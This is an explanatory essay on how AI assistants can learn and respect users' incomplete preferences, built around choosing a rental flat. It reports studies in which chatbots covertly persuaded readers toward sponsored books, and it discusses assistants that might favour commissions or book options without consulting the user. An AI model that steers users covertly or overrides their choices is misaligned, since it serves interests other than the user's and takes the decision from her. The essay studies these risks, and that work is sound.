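Even with unlimited answers and a perfect fit, the assistant can recover α, β and the sum of the utilities, but it can't separate γ from the size of the disagreement between the utilities. For example, if the utilities are w and h with γ = 0.5, replacing them with two mixtures, 85% w with 15% h and the reverse, while raising γ to 0.71 leaves every probability unchanged. The assistant therefore can't tell from the data whether the user has a pure interest in her working life or two milder mixed outlooks, but it doesn't need to know this to predict her answers.

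With two utilities, the only other ambiguity is which is which. With three or more, there are infinitely many ways to rotate the part of the utilities that expresses disagreement without changing any prediction, so it would be a mistake to label three fitted utilities "commute", "space" and "friends".

The choice of questions matters too. Drago and colleagues analyse a version in which each utility is a weighted sum of k known features, and their condition for recovering it requires at least k(k + 1) ÷ 2 different feature gaps. With ten features, that is at least 55 gaps, more than most people looking for a flat would tolerate.

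They also need the same trade at two sizes, to separate a general readiness to say "cannot rank" from real conflict. A and B differ by 4 and −4, while a flat at (7, 4) and one at (5, 6) differ by 2 and −2. In the first set of figures above, halving the trade lowers the chance of "cannot rank" from 82% to 53%. Someone who presses the button out of habit would press it about as often for either pair. This gives the assistant another check on users who press it to save effort, though it won't work for someone as strict as the flat-hunter, who can't rank either pair.

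The only experiment in the paper is a simulation. A program moved around a grid of 25 squares, and an artificial expert, which followed the model exactly, compared 5,000 pairs of routes. With two goals, reaching one corner and staying near the top row, the fitted rewards closely matched the true ones over ten runs. With a third goal, avoiding obstacles, part of the obstacle penalty appeared in the fitted rewards for the other two goals, as expected from the rotation problem. The researchers gave the program the true value of γ. The simulation illustrates the mathematics but doesn't test how well the four scores describe people.

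### Other reasons for an undecided answer

Drago and colleagues' model explains "cannot rank" by conflict plus a constant. The causes that *Indecision Modeling* lists also include closeness and overall appeal. Written as simple rules for the flats, with cut-offs chosen for illustration, they make different predictions:

| She is undecided when | A or B | A+ or B | A+ or A |
|---|---|---|---|
| The totals are within 1 point | undecided | undecided | undecided |
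| Both totals are above 10 | undecided | undecided | undecided |
| Each flat is better on one score | undecided | undecided | A+ |

Only the conflict rule matches the flat-hunter. The other two rules use only the totals, which are 11.8 and 11 both for A+ and B and for A+ and A. Whatever their cut-offs, they can't leave her undecided about A+ and B without also leaving her undecided about A+ and A, where she does have a preference.

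Another user might well follow one of the other rules. The assistant can fit each rule to part of a user's answers and keep the rule that best predicts the rest. It should do this separately for each user, because a rule that fits a group on average may describe few of its members.

### Learning from the flats she ticks

Sometimes the assistant has sets of acceptable options rather than answers about pairs. Benavoli and colleagues learn from these sets with *Gaussian processes*, which are probability distributions over functions. Before seeing any data, the assistant treats every smooth utility function as possible and expects similar flats to have similar values. Each set the user ticks rules out some of these functions. The rest give a range of plausible values for every flat, including ones she has never seen. The range is narrower for flats similar to those she has judged.

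In their version with several utilities, a ticked set has to pass two checks:

- No ticked option beats another ticked option by every utility.
- No utility puts a rejected option above all the ticked ones.

If the user ticks both A and B, a single utility without ties fails the first check because it must rank one of them higher. If the model has two utilities, the assistant learns that they rank A and B in opposite orders. If the user then ticks A+ and B from {A, B, A+}, neither utility can rank A above both A+ and B. To allow for mistakes in the user's answers, Benavoli and colleagues replace each yes-or-no comparison in the checks with a probability that depends on how far apart the values are.

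In their demonstration with two hidden utilities, an artificial chooser picks from options that are numbers from 1 to 9. Option 6.8 has utilities of 9.47 and 3.05, and option 2.8 has 7.25 and 1.79. Between these two, the chooser takes only 6.8 because it is higher on both utilities. Option 5.2 has utilities of 9.10 and 8.88, which are lower than 6.8's on the first and higher on the second, so between 5.2 and 6.8 the chooser takes both options.

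With this method, the assistant can learn which flats are better by each of the two utilities but not by how much, since squaring every positive utility value would leave all the choices unchanged. That is enough to find dominated flats, but not to calculate a fair rate of exchange between commuting and friends. Drago and colleagues' model can also learn how much better one flat is than another, but only because it assumes that her chance of each answer depends on the sizes of these differences in utility.

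Benavoli and colleagues' artificial chooser accepts every option that is best by at least one utility, so from {A, B, M} it accepts A and B. A user who accepts every undominated flat would also tick M, the compromise. Both sets of answers pass the two checks, so the method can learn from either user. But the assistant has to make a further assumption of its own to predict whether a user will tick a compromise.

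### One conflicted user or several decided ones

Companies usually pool answers from many people, which creates another reason for a single score to fail. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that even if each person's choices follow a Bradley–Terry model, the pooled choices don't in general follow one. A single score fitted to the pooled choices ranks each option by how often a random person prefers it to a random alternative, so the ranking depends on which alternatives the company showed. In one of the paper's examples, with two types of user and three options, raising the third option's share of the comparisons from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two.

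Pooling can also favour options that few people want. In another example, a third of users strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones, and a third slightly prefer a medium length. Long and short summaries each have a higher average value than medium ones, but the fitted score ranks medium ones first.

A bad fit therefore doesn't show that anyone's preferences are incomplete. Shirali and colleagues assume that each type of user has a single utility, and they show that nobody can recover the average utility from anonymous answers, however many there are. A second answer from the same person makes a useful correction possible. Second answers also help to separate conflict within a person from disagreement between people. Compare users who weigh the flats afresh, as in Lemma 4, with users who put a steady weight of either 0.7 or 0.3 on working life:

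| Who is answering | Picks A over B | Gives the same answer when asked again | Picks A over B and B over A+ in one sitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who weigh the flats afresh each time | 50% | 50% | 19% |
| Half with a weight of 0.7, half with 0.3 | 50% | 100% | never |
| One user whose weight is 0.7 or 0.3 by the day | 50% | 100% that day, 50% on another | never |

The last column works because picking A over B requires a weight above 0.5 and picking B over A+ requires one below 0.45, so no fixed weight allows both. Two partners taking turns on a shared account would look much like the user in the last row, so the assistant should compare answers within a sitting before comparing them across weeks.

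A few repeated questions can be very informative. Under fresh weighing, a user asked twice about each of five pairs like A and B has about a 3% chance of giving matching answers on all five. The assistant can fit a model that gives each user her own mean weight t and strength s, and the estimate of s will depend mostly on the repeats.

Yet someone who can't rank the flats might always take the shorter commute when she has to pick. Her answers will then give a very high s, as if she had a clear preference, so the assistant still needs to offer "I can't rank these" as an option some of the time.

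### Checking the fit

A model with more utilities will nearly always fit the answers it was trained on at least as well as a model with fewer, so the assistant has to test it on answers it held back. Counting correct predictions is a weak test. In Nielsen and Rigotti's main experiment, people skipped about 3% of comparisons, so a model that never predicted a skip would have been right about skipping about 97% of the time.

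The logarithmic loss is better because it penalises confident mistakes. If she says "cannot rank", a model that gave that answer a probability of 82% has a loss of 0.2, while one that gave it 5% has a loss of 3.0. A tie model has no separate probability for "cannot rank". To compare it with a four-answer model, the assistant should combine "equally good" and "cannot rank" into one category in both the predictions and the answers.

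If the assistant holds back single answers at random, a model can often predict them from her other answers about the same flats. Holding back every answer about one flat is closer to the real task of predicting her view of a new listing.

The assistant should test improved pairs separately, because the predictions of the one-score tie model and the two-utility model differ most there. It could fit both models to her answers about A+, A, A− and B, holding out the comparison of A− with B. The tie model predicts that she will usually prefer B, for the reason given above, while the two-utility model predicts "cannot rank". A single answer could be a slip, so the assistant should repeat the test with several flats and improve the rival flat too.

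Drago and colleagues mostly assume that the developer knows how many utilities there are, but they suggest using held-out answers to find the number. The assistant would fit one utility, then two, then three, and stop when its predictions of the held-out answers no longer improve. This avoids the search for the order dimension and works even when some answers are slips. It gives the number of utilities the data can support, which may be smaller than the number the user has.

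The assistant can check whether the procedure finds conflict where there is none by running it on simulated users who have a complete ranking and make mistakes at a realistic rate. If the procedure often chooses two utilities for these users, then choosing two for a real user is weak evidence of conflict. The procedure can also miss a utility, and held-out comparisons may not reveal the error, however many the assistant uses. For example, the third utility of the user who also cares about balance shows only when the assistant asks about a gamble.

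## Choosing which options to show

A fitted model tells the assistant which flats the user would turn down for another, but it seldom leaves just one. Suppose A, B, M and C are on the market. The assistant can draw up its list in four steps:

1. Remove the dominated flats.
2. Decide which of the others are worth showing.
3. Cut the list to a length she can cope with.
4. Decide on the order, the wording and whether to preselect anything.

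The first step removes C, since she prefers each of the other three. This also stops C from making similar flats look more attractive by comparison, as the inferior products in Dhar's studies seem to have done. The assistant should still keep dominated flats in reserve. If A− were also on the market, the assistant would remove it because A is better, but should restore it as soon as someone else rented A. The assistant should also recheck near misses such as A−, because a small error in its scores could have led it to remove them wrongly.

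A bad flat can pass the first step. A windowless studio above her office might score 9 for working life and 0.5 for home life. No other flat scores higher for working life, so comparing it with the others will never remove it. The assistant has to ask what she would refuse outright, such as any home-life score below 2, and apply that limit separately.

### Two filters

That leaves A, B and M. One rule keeps every undominated flat, so all three stay. The other, like the artificial chooser of Benavoli and colleagues, keeps only flats that rank first under at least one utility function, so it removes M.

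The second rule is too harsh if the assistant applies it only to the two raw scores. A flat at (7, 5.5) would come first on neither, yet at equal weights it scores 6.25, ahead of A and B on 5.5. A fairer version keeps a flat if any weighting of the two scores puts it first. M fails this test too:

| Weight on working life | A | B | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 7 | 4.5 |
| 0.25 | 4.25 | 6.25 | 4.75 |
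| 0.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5 |
| 0.75 | 6.75 | 4.75 | 5.25 |
| 1 | 8 | 4 | 5.5 |

M doesn't rank first at the weights in between either, because the average of A's and B's weighted scores is always half a point above M's, so at least one of them beats it. Although M is a compromise, it ranks second for people who lean clearly one way and last only for people who weigh the two scores about equally.

She has no reason to want M off the list, because she prefers neither A nor B to M. This is true even if she prefers a coin flip between A and B to M. The case for dropping M is that the coin flip has better expected scores, but it would leave her with either a home-life score of 3 or a working-life score of 4, and she may want a flat that avoids both. Averages would matter more if she were choosing a restaurant every Friday, because she could alternate, but she is signing only one lease.

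The weighting filter also needs more information. We can tell whether M is undominated from how the flats rank on each score, but whether some weighting puts it first depends on how much each extra point is worth to her. If she minds low scores much more than she enjoys high ones, M can come first. The method that learns from ticked sets doesn't reveal how much she values each extra point, so it can't support this filter.

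Some systems apply the weighting filter implicitly. Drago and colleagues say that the aim with several objectives is to recover all undominated behaviours, but their guarantee for what a program does after learning covers only those that weighted sums can find. An assistant that searches this way will miss M, however well it has learned her utilities.

With three flats, the assistant should show M. If dozens of flats are undominated, the weighting filter can help decide which to cut first, provided that one or two compromises survive. Both rules are practical for long lists because the assistant can filter the listings from two websites separately, pool the remaining flats and filter again, and get the same result as filtering everything at once.

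### Shortlists for a hidden ranking

Most research on shortlists assumes that the user has a complete ranking that the system hasn't discovered yet. *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2020) gives the clearest account of this approach. If a user choosing a flat gives working life a fixed weight that the assistant doesn't know, the *regret* of a recommendation is how far it falls short of the best flat at her true weight. A cautious assistant tries to keep the largest possible regret small.

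If the assistant shows only A and her true weight on working life is 0, she gets 3 instead of the 7 that B would have given her, a regret of 4. If it shows only M, her regret is highest at the two extreme weights, where it is 2.5. If it shows two flats, she picks the one that is better at her own weight, so her regret is measured from that flat.

| Flats shown | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|
| A alone, or B alone | 4 |
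| M alone | 2.5 |
| M with either A or B | 2.5 |
| A and B | 0 |

The safest single flat is therefore M, which the weighting filter removes, but the safest pair doesn't include M. An assistant that started with the safest single flat and added a second would never reach that pair. Listing the flats with the highest expected scores can also fail. If the assistant thinks the user leans slightly towards working life, with an average weight of 0.55, then A and the identical flat upstairs both score 5.75 and B scores 5.35, so the list's top two flats would be the same.

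Viappiani and Boutilier's main result is that the best shortlist of a given length is also the best question of that length. If the user picks A from {A, B}, her weight on working life must be at least 0.5, and A is the best flat on the market at every such weight. If she picks A from {A, M}, the assistant learns only that her weight is at least 0.375, and A could still be a point worse for her than the best flat, so {A, B} is the better question as well as the better shortlist.

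No question can leave a lower worst-case regret than asking her to choose from the best shortlist. If she picks x from that shortlist, recommending x from then on has a worst-case regret no higher than the shortlist's, because x is what she would have taken from it. For any other question, the flats the assistant would recommend after each possible answer form a shortlist whose worst-case regret is no higher than the regret the question leaves. The best shortlist has a worst-case regret at least as low as that one's, so the other question can't do better. Viappiani and Boutilier prove a similar result for an assistant that puts probabilities on her possible weights, and find that the results hold up when users sometimes answer wrongly.

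This method assumes that the user has a true weight to find. They call that assumption a methodological convenience and acknowledge that people often construct preferences while deciding. The flat-hunter can't rank A and B, but the assistant asks her to pick one, so she taps A. The assistant concludes that her weight is at least 0.5, its regret falls to zero, and it stops asking and hides B. If she had tapped B, it would have concluded the opposite with equal confidence. If it instead lets her answer "I can't rank these", that answer rules out no weights, so the worst-case regret of the best single flat stays at 2.5 however often the assistant asks. A program that keeps asking until the regret is small would therefore never stop.

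The assistant needs a different stopping rule for her, such as stopping when her answers no longer change which flats are undominated. It can still use the regret calculation to choose a short list that covers different trade-offs, which helps it avoid showing five flats with short commutes and none near her friends. But it should treat her pick from the list as a decision about that flat, not as a measurement of her weights.

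### How long the list should be

Dong, Jhunjhunwala and Kanoria (2026), in *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search*, model the length of a list as a choice between two kinds of effort. The user can explain more of what she wants, or she can say little and look through more options. In the model, the effort of looking grows with the logarithm of the list's length, so going from two options to four adds as much effort as going from ten to twenty. If the assistant draws each suggestion from its beliefs about her ideal product, it is sometimes best to do a bit of both, depending on how hard each is. If the assistant can also tune how closely the suggestions follow what she said, then for products with many features it is best to rely on whichever is easier.

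The paper's example with 15 features gives a list of 15 products, though the quoted growth rate of 0.15 per feature would make it nearer ten. The model assumes that the user has a single true preference, so she would need only one recommendation if she could explain it perfectly. The flat-hunter's preferences are incomplete, so she would still need to see A, B and M even if she explained them perfectly.

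Experiments on list length have had conflicting results. UCLA Anderson Review's *As Few as Three Options Can Be Too Many for Online Shoppers* describes the largest, which took place at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba in 2020. When shoppers asked a seller about a product and didn't buy within five minutes, they got a message recommending one to four products. More than 1.6 million people saw these messages. Messages with two products led to the most clicks and purchases, and the drop at three or four was larger for expensive items.

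That is strong evidence about follow-up messages but weaker evidence about flats. The product the shopper had asked about always came first, so these shoppers already had a candidate. And the experiment counted purchases, which don't show whether a longer list would have helped someone choose better.

Other studies support longer lists. In *Let me decide*, Newman, Haran and Fink asked 240 people to describe the holiday they wanted and then choose one. People accepted recommendations more often when they saw more of them. The researchers attribute this to the users' sense of autonomy, although a longer list is also more likely to contain something a person likes. In *Decisions With ChatGPT*, people responded well to as many as 60 options from the chatbot. Neither result shows that an undecided user could choose from 60 flats, because people may like a long list and still struggle to choose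 from it.

An assistant could show every option that scores close to the top, instead of a fixed number of options. Jansen's prototype in *Client Exits* (2026) highlights any option within one standard deviation of the top score, calculated from all the scores. At equal weights, A and B score 5.5, M 5 and C 2.5. The standard deviation is about 1.2, so the prototype would highlight A, B and M. But if the assistant removes C first, as it should, the standard deviation falls to about 0.24 and M drops out. Whether she hears about M, the compromise, would then depend on whether a bad flat was on the market. Jansen presents the rule as a working definition, not as a test of equivalence.

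Three flats is a reasonable list for the flat-hunter. If the screen has room for only two, the assistant can show A and B and note that there is also a flat in between.

Developers may have to use code to limit how many options an assistant shows. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) tested four language models as personal assistants for simulated users. Even when the researchers told the models that a user wanted few alternatives, the models tended to add options they hadn't chosen.

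### Order, defaults and the top pick

How an assistant presents flats has little effect when a user clearly prefers one, but it may decide which one she picks when she can't rank them. Suppose 1,000 people can't rank flats A and B, and 70% of them take whichever is listed first. Then 700 will take A if it is listed first, but only 300 will if B is. An assistant that learned only from choices made with A first would wrongly conclude that people prefer A. It would then keep listing A first, and the choices that followed would seem to confirm its conclusion.

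The 70% figure is only for illustration, but people do favour options shown early. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) reports that when options appeared in random order, humans favoured the early ones far more than most language models did.

If a language model does the shortlisting, order can also affect which flats the user sees. In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026), a test of several models, a hotel was 3.7 percentage points less likely to be recommended in fifth place than in first. Position hardly affected most models, but one older model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, gave the first hotel an advantage of about 26 points. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found large position effects in the shopping agents of that time, and the favoured positions varied between models. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market, agents accepted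 the first proposal between 60% and 100% of the time and almost never accepted the third. Some bought before a second proposal had arrived.

The newer of these studies found the smaller effects, but the tasks differ too much to conclude that the problem is going away. A developer can check for order effects by giving the model the same options in several orders. If the model shortlists a flat only when it is listed first, it isn't really comparing the flats.

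Wording may matter more than order. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 regular readers of e-books choose a book to receive, and secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. These are the shares of readers who chose a sponsored book:

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose one |
|---|---|
| Near the top of ordinary search results | 22.4% |
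| First in a chatbot's list, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% |

Moving the books to the front of the chatbot's list made no reliable difference compared with search, whereas persuasive descriptions more than doubled the share. Only 22% of the readers in the openly persuasive but unlabelled version noticed any steering. Afterwards, everyone could swap their book for a dollar, and the persuaded readers kept theirs about as often as the others. This could be because many readers had no ranking among several appealing books, or because they were indifferent or the chatbot had convinced them. An assistant that calls A "bright and superbly connected" and B "a bit far out" could settle the flat-hunter's choice in the same way, even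 if nobody told it to sell anything.

Defaults can have a similar effect. In a 2003 study, Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked people whether they would be organ donors. When people had to opt in, 42% agreed, compared with 82% when they had to opt out and 79% when there was no default. In 2013, Scott Halpern and colleagues studied a problem closer to the flat-hunter's, in which seriously ill patients filled in instructions for their future care. When comfort care was already ticked on the form, 77% chose it, compared with 61% when nothing was ticked and 43% when life-extending care was ticked. The researchers later told the patients about the defaults and let them change their answers, but few did. Many may have had no ranking for the default to override. Some may also have taken the ticked box as a doctor's advice.

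Common design advice doesn't account for incomplete preferences. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) recommends offering a small number of varied options, putting the most likely one first and preselecting it where that makes sense. This suits a user with a favourite the assistant can guess. But neither A nor B is the more likely choice, and if the assistant preselected one of the flats, she could end up with it only because she had no reason to change it.

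A single "top pick" goes further, because the user never sees the other flats. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) argues that giving one seemingly complete answer to each request steers people towards popular views without their knowing it. *Straight to the Product* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026) shows how closely people follow what an assistant names, by linking their conversations with AI assistants to their later browsing at twenty large retailers. On days when people opened a product page at the shop the assistant had named, 44% viewed a product from their own answer, compared with 1.5% who viewed one from a similar answer given to someone else.

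Naming several products instead of one made no detectable difference to how often people visited a named product. People also kept browsing, and looked at two or more products slightly more often than on their other visits. Iannelli and Ai work for a company that tracks how brands appear in AI answers, and their data cover visits but not purchases. Still, the results give an assistant no reason to think that naming M alongside A and B would stop the user from following up.

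So the assistant should show the flats side by side in shuffled order, tell her the order is shuffled, and preselect nothing. It can say what each flat is good for rather than naming a best one: A has the shortest commute, B is nearest her friends, and M is middling on both. The descriptions should be about equally long, and each should mention a drawback. Position can still affect her choice, but shuffling stops the assistant from pushing every user the same way. If she asks which flat it would choose, it can answer with a condition, such as "A if you expect to be in the office most days".

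### Facts, values or time

If she looks at the three flats and still can't choose, the assistant can give her more information, help her think about what matters to her, or suggest that she wait. More information is the right response when she is missing a fact. *Decision-aware User Simulation Agent for Evaluating Conversational Recommender Systems* (2026) summarizes earlier consumer research as showing that more details about each option can improve decisions, while more options can make them worse when they bring further trade-offs. So train times for B would help her more than a fourth undominated flat.

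Medicine has the best evidence on helping undecided people. A *patient decision aid* is a leaflet, video or website that describes the options for a treatment or test, often including doing nothing for now, and the benefits and harms of each. It also helps patients work out how much those benefits and harms matter to them. In a 2024 review for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence, Dawn Stacey and colleagues combined the results of 209 trials with about 108,000 participants. Compared with usual care, decision aids raised scores on knowledge tests by about 12 points out of 100. They also raised people's ratings of how well informed they felt by about 10 points, and of how clear they were about their values by about 8.

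An earlier version of the review, from 2014, found that across 18 trials, the share of people still undecided afterwards was about 40% lower with a decision aid than without one. So facts and reflection can resolve a good deal of indecision about treatment, though some people still hadn't decided by the end. The trials can't show how much of the indecision was incomparability, because they didn't offer patients a slightly improved treatment to see whether they stayed undecided. Most aids also combined facts with questions about values, so it's hard to tell which helped.

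To help her with values, the assistant has to ask about the trade itself. It could ask which she would miss more after a year in the flat, the short commute or her friends, as well as the question about extra rent that Dhar's results suggest. It should ask the question twice, starting once from A and once from B, because the starting point can act as a default. If she answers the two versions differently, she hasn't settled the trade, and the assistant shouldn't use either answer to remove a flat.

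Assistants may rarely suggest that users wait. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (Tannenbaum, 2026) examined 67 conversations about buying or booking something, dated between April 2023 and July 2025. The assistant offered options or places to buy in 52 of them and advised the user to drop or postpone the purchase in none. The sample was small and came from a marketing company's database, and the study relied on labels from a single AI model, so it can't show how often current assistants give such advice.

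Waiting makes sense if something useful could happen in time, such as a trial run of the commute or a new listing. Under her strict rule, a new flat would have to score at least 8 and 7 to match or beat both A and B. The assistant should tell her if such flats are rare.

The assistant should also tell the flat-hunter what she risks by waiting, which may be less than she fears. Suppose A and B each have an independent 30% chance of being taken this week. A user who preferred A would have a 30% chance of losing her favourite, whereas the flat-hunter, who prefers neither, has a 9% chance of losing both. If only one is taken, she still has a flat that she doesn't rank below the one she lost, although she may well miss the shorter commute.

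## Deciding when the user has not ranked the options

Sometimes the user can't wait. Suppose the flat-hunter has reserved flat M and can still switch at no cost. At eleven o'clock, the letting agents for A and B tell the assistant that they will let both flats to other people at noon. The assistant has permission to book for her. It can also message her, though she may not look at her phone in time. She can't rank A, B and M, so her preferences don't tell the assistant what to do. It could follow any of five policies:

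| Policy | What happens | Justification | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return the choice | It messages her and waits | The decision is hers, and she may know something it doesn't | She misses the deadline, or is as stuck as before |
| Keep the status quo | She keeps M | It never moves her to a flat she doesn't prefer | The result depends on what she happened to reserve first |
| Pick any undominated flat | It books A or B, or leaves M in place | She prefers no available flat to the one she gets | Something other than her preferences settles the matter |
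| Randomise | It tosses a coin and books A or B | It favours neither flat | She may resent leaving her home to chance |
| Impose weights | It puts 60% on working life, say, and books A | It gives a consistent answer for every pair | The answer comes from the weights, not from her |

Returning the choice to the user is the safest policy when she can answer and waiting would do little harm. If she doesn't reply, though, she keeps M by default, even if nobody intended that.

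*Why Not Subagents?* describes a strict form of the status quo policy. In its example, two people sharing a pizza accept a swap only if both prefer the new topping. Applied to the flats, this rule would let the assistant give up M only for a flat that scores no lower than M on either count (5.5 and 4.5) and higher on at least one. But if she had reserved A last week, the same rule would have kept her in A.

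The status quo is also a default. *Nudges and incomplete preferences* (2022) points out that the usual model of nudging overlooks people who haven't settled how much of one consideration they would give up for another. When such people haven't ranked the options, a default is easier to defend because it doesn't override a ranking, but it may entirely determine what they choose.

A rule that lets the assistant pick any undominated flat also lets it favour its maker. If A's agent pays the maker £200 per booking and B's agent pays nothing, the assistant could always book A without breaking the rule. Tossing a coin between A and B prevents this, and a user who judges gambles by their expected scores would also prefer the toss to keeping M.

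Imposed weights are easier to accept when little is at stake. Hill (2016), in *Incomplete preferences and confidence*, proposes that someone lacks a preference when her confidence in the relevant beliefs is too low for the stakes. One way to choose then is to rely only on the beliefs she holds with enough confidence. Hill's theory concerns beliefs, but an assistant could treat the user's trade-offs similarly. To pick between two viewing times, it can guess that she weighs work and home equally. To choose a year's lease, it should use only trade-offs she has clearly accepted.

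The assistant can often avoid the problem by asking the user in advance: "If A and B are about to be taken and I can't reach you, should I keep M, book one of them or toss a coin?" She may be able to answer even though she can't rank the flats.

### When an assistant should ask

An *assistance game* is a model in which an assistant serves a person whose utility it has to learn. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analysed a simple version in 2017, and Benavoli and colleagues adapted it so that the assistant learns from recorded choices. The person has a status quo, and the assistant has found an alternative. The assistant can book the alternative at once, do nothing, or let her choose between the alternative and the status quo. Its payoff is the utility she ends up with.

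Suppose for now that the user has a complete ranking. The flat she has reserved is worth 5 to her, and the assistant thinks a new flat is equally likely to be worth 8 or 3 to her.

| Action | She never errs | She errs 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Book the new flat | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Do nothing | 5 | 5 |
| Hand the choice back | 6.5 | 6.0 |

Handing the decision back to the user is best as long as she chooses wrongly less than 40% of the time, because she knows which flat is better and the assistant doesn't. If the assistant were certain that the new flat was worth 8, it would get 8 by booking it, and less by handing the decision back unless she never chose wrongly.

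Benavoli and colleagues prove this pattern in general. If the user never errs, handing the choice back to her is always at least as good as acting. If she sometimes errs, handing it back can be best only when the assistant is uncertain of her utility. In their simulation of 1,000 users, each with 30 error-prone comparisons, an assistant that kept only its single best estimate of a user's utility never handed the choice back.

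The result changes if the assistant is penalised for each message. An assistant that is already certain of the answer then never asks, even when the user never errs, because it would incur the penalty and learn nothing. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that a user who wants to stay in charge shouldn't penalise the assistant for contacting her.

### What forced answers do to the game

Now suppose the assistant has learned about the flat-hunter only from forced choices. Under the model in which she weighs her two scores afresh each time, she picks A+ over B 62% of the time, so she appears to prefer A+ and sometimes choose B by mistake. The assistant takes the flats' scores at equal weights, 5.9 and 5.5, as their true worth to her. Booking A+ then gives 5.9, while letting her choose gives 0.62 × 5.9 + 0.38 × 5.5, or about 5.75. If the assistant is certain of these figures, it books A+ without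 asking to prevent her from choosing B, even though that wouldn't be a mistake because she hasn't ranked the two flats.

An assistant that tracks its uncertainty would ask more often. But its uncertainty shrinks as it collects forced answers, even though the user remains just as undecided.

Benavoli and colleagues' remedy is to let her say that she can't rank two options. The assistant then learns several utilities, and each action's payoff becomes a list of numbers, one per utility, so one action can dominate another just as one flat can. A user who never errs takes the new flat if she prefers it and otherwise keeps what she has. Their Proposition 5 then gives four results about handing the choice back:

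| User | Assistant is certain of her utilities | Assistant is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Never errs | never dominated | never dominated |
| Errs at random | always dominated | depends on the case |

This restores the earlier pattern, but "never dominated" is a weak guarantee. Suppose she has reserved B, and the assistant, certain of all the scores, has found A. If it leaves the choice to her, she keeps B, at (4, 7). If it books A, she gets (8, 3). Neither result dominates the other, so the proposition doesn't rule out booking A without consulting her. Benavoli and colleagues say that their results hold specifically when one action is strictly better than the other, and that otherwise the assistant remains undecided.

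That restriction matters even more when the assistant is uncertain. Suppose she has reserved M, and the assistant knows only that a new flat is equally likely to be A or B. If it hands the choice back, she looks at the flat, can't rank it against M, and keeps M, which scores (5.5, 4.5). If it books the flat unseen, the expected scores are (6, 5). Booking has the higher expected score on both counts, so handing the choice back *is* dominated, even though she makes no mistake.

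The proof fails in this case because it applies a standard inequality to each utility separately, as if she could take the higher score on each, when she has to choose one flat. The proof does work if one of the two flats, whichever it is, is sure to be better by every utility. The problem remains with the normal distributions that the paper uses. If the new flat's lead over M on each score is independently normal, with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, booking it gains her an average of 1 point on each score, while handing the choice back gains her 0.91.

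The claim about a user who makes mistakes needs the same restriction. Picking at random between flats A and B gives expected scores of (6, 5), and neither flat does better than that on both scores.

When a user is forced to choose between options she can't rank, her choices can look like mistakes, which is a bad reason for an assistant to overrule her. An "I can't rank these" button removes that reason, but it doesn't give the assistant a reason to ask her.

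The game also assumes that the assistant's only goal is what is good for the user, which excludes commissions. It assumes that she answers honestly and that the assistant knows how error-prone she is. Benavoli and colleagues cite work by Garber and colleagues showing that the guarantees fail when the user and the assistant hold different beliefs about the world.

### Two letting agents and a coin

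In the case of M and the unseen flat, expected scores favour booking, yet she wouldn't switch if she saw the flat. Hare (2010) posed a sharper version of this conflict in *Take the sugar*, which philosophers call *opaque sweetening*. A coin toss determines which of two closed boxes holds item A and which holds item B, and someone then adds a dollar to one of the boxes. You can't rank A and B, and adding a dollar to either doesn't change that. Must you take the box with the dollar?

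Suppose two letting agents, Price and Quinn, toss a coin to decide who handles flat A and who handles flat B. Quinn adds a better desk and a larger balcony to whichever flat Quinn gets, turning A into A+ or B into B+. The assistant has to book through one of them without knowing how the coin landed.

| Coin | Price offers | Quinn offers |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | A (8, 3) | B+ (4.4, 7.4) |
| Tails | B (4, 7) | A+ (8.4, 3.4) |
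| Expected scores | (6, 5) | (6.4, 5.4) |

Quinn's expected scores are higher on both counts. But the user can't rank B+ against A on heads, or A+ against B on tails, so she has no preference for Quinn's flat however the coin landed.

The simplest argument for choosing Quinn starts with a case in which Price has left the business. Quinn holds A or B, depending on the coin, and offers it to her with or without the improvements. She should obviously take the improvements. In both this choice and the choice between Price and Quinn, one option gives her even odds of A+ or B+, and the other gives her even odds of A or B. If only the chances matter, she should also choose Quinn over Price.

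Hare develops this idea into a theory called *prospectism*, in which an action is permissible if it has the highest expected utility under at least one way of filling the gaps in the user's ranking. Every such way puts A+ above A and B+ above B, so Quinn always has the higher expected utility.

*Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017) reaches the same conclusion using stochastic dominance, which compares gambles by their chances of yielding something at least as good as any given outcome. Quinn and Price are each 50% likely to supply a flat at least as good as A, and 50% likely to supply one at least as good as B. Only Quinn can supply one as good as A+ or B+.

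Someone who doubts the principle in exactly these cases won't find that persuasive. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, therefore start from choices without any incomparability. The user prefers A to C and B to C. If a gamble gives her A or C with equal chances, she shouldn't care which result of the toss brings which flat. The same is true of B and C. Now consider four offers that depend on the roll of a die:

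| Offer | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 | 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | A | B | C |
| II | C | B | A |
| III | B | C | A |
| IV | B | A | C |

Each offer differs from the one above it only by swapping C with A or with B. She should therefore be indifferent between neighbouring offers and, by transitivity, between I and IV. Both give her C on a 5 or 6, so she can ignore those rolls. On the other rolls, one offer gives her A on a low roll and B on a middle one, and the other gives her the reverse. So she shouldn't care which agent has A and which has B. If neither flat had improvements, Price and Quinn would be equally good choices. Quinn's improvements make the flat better whether the coin lands heads or tails, so she should prefer Quinn.

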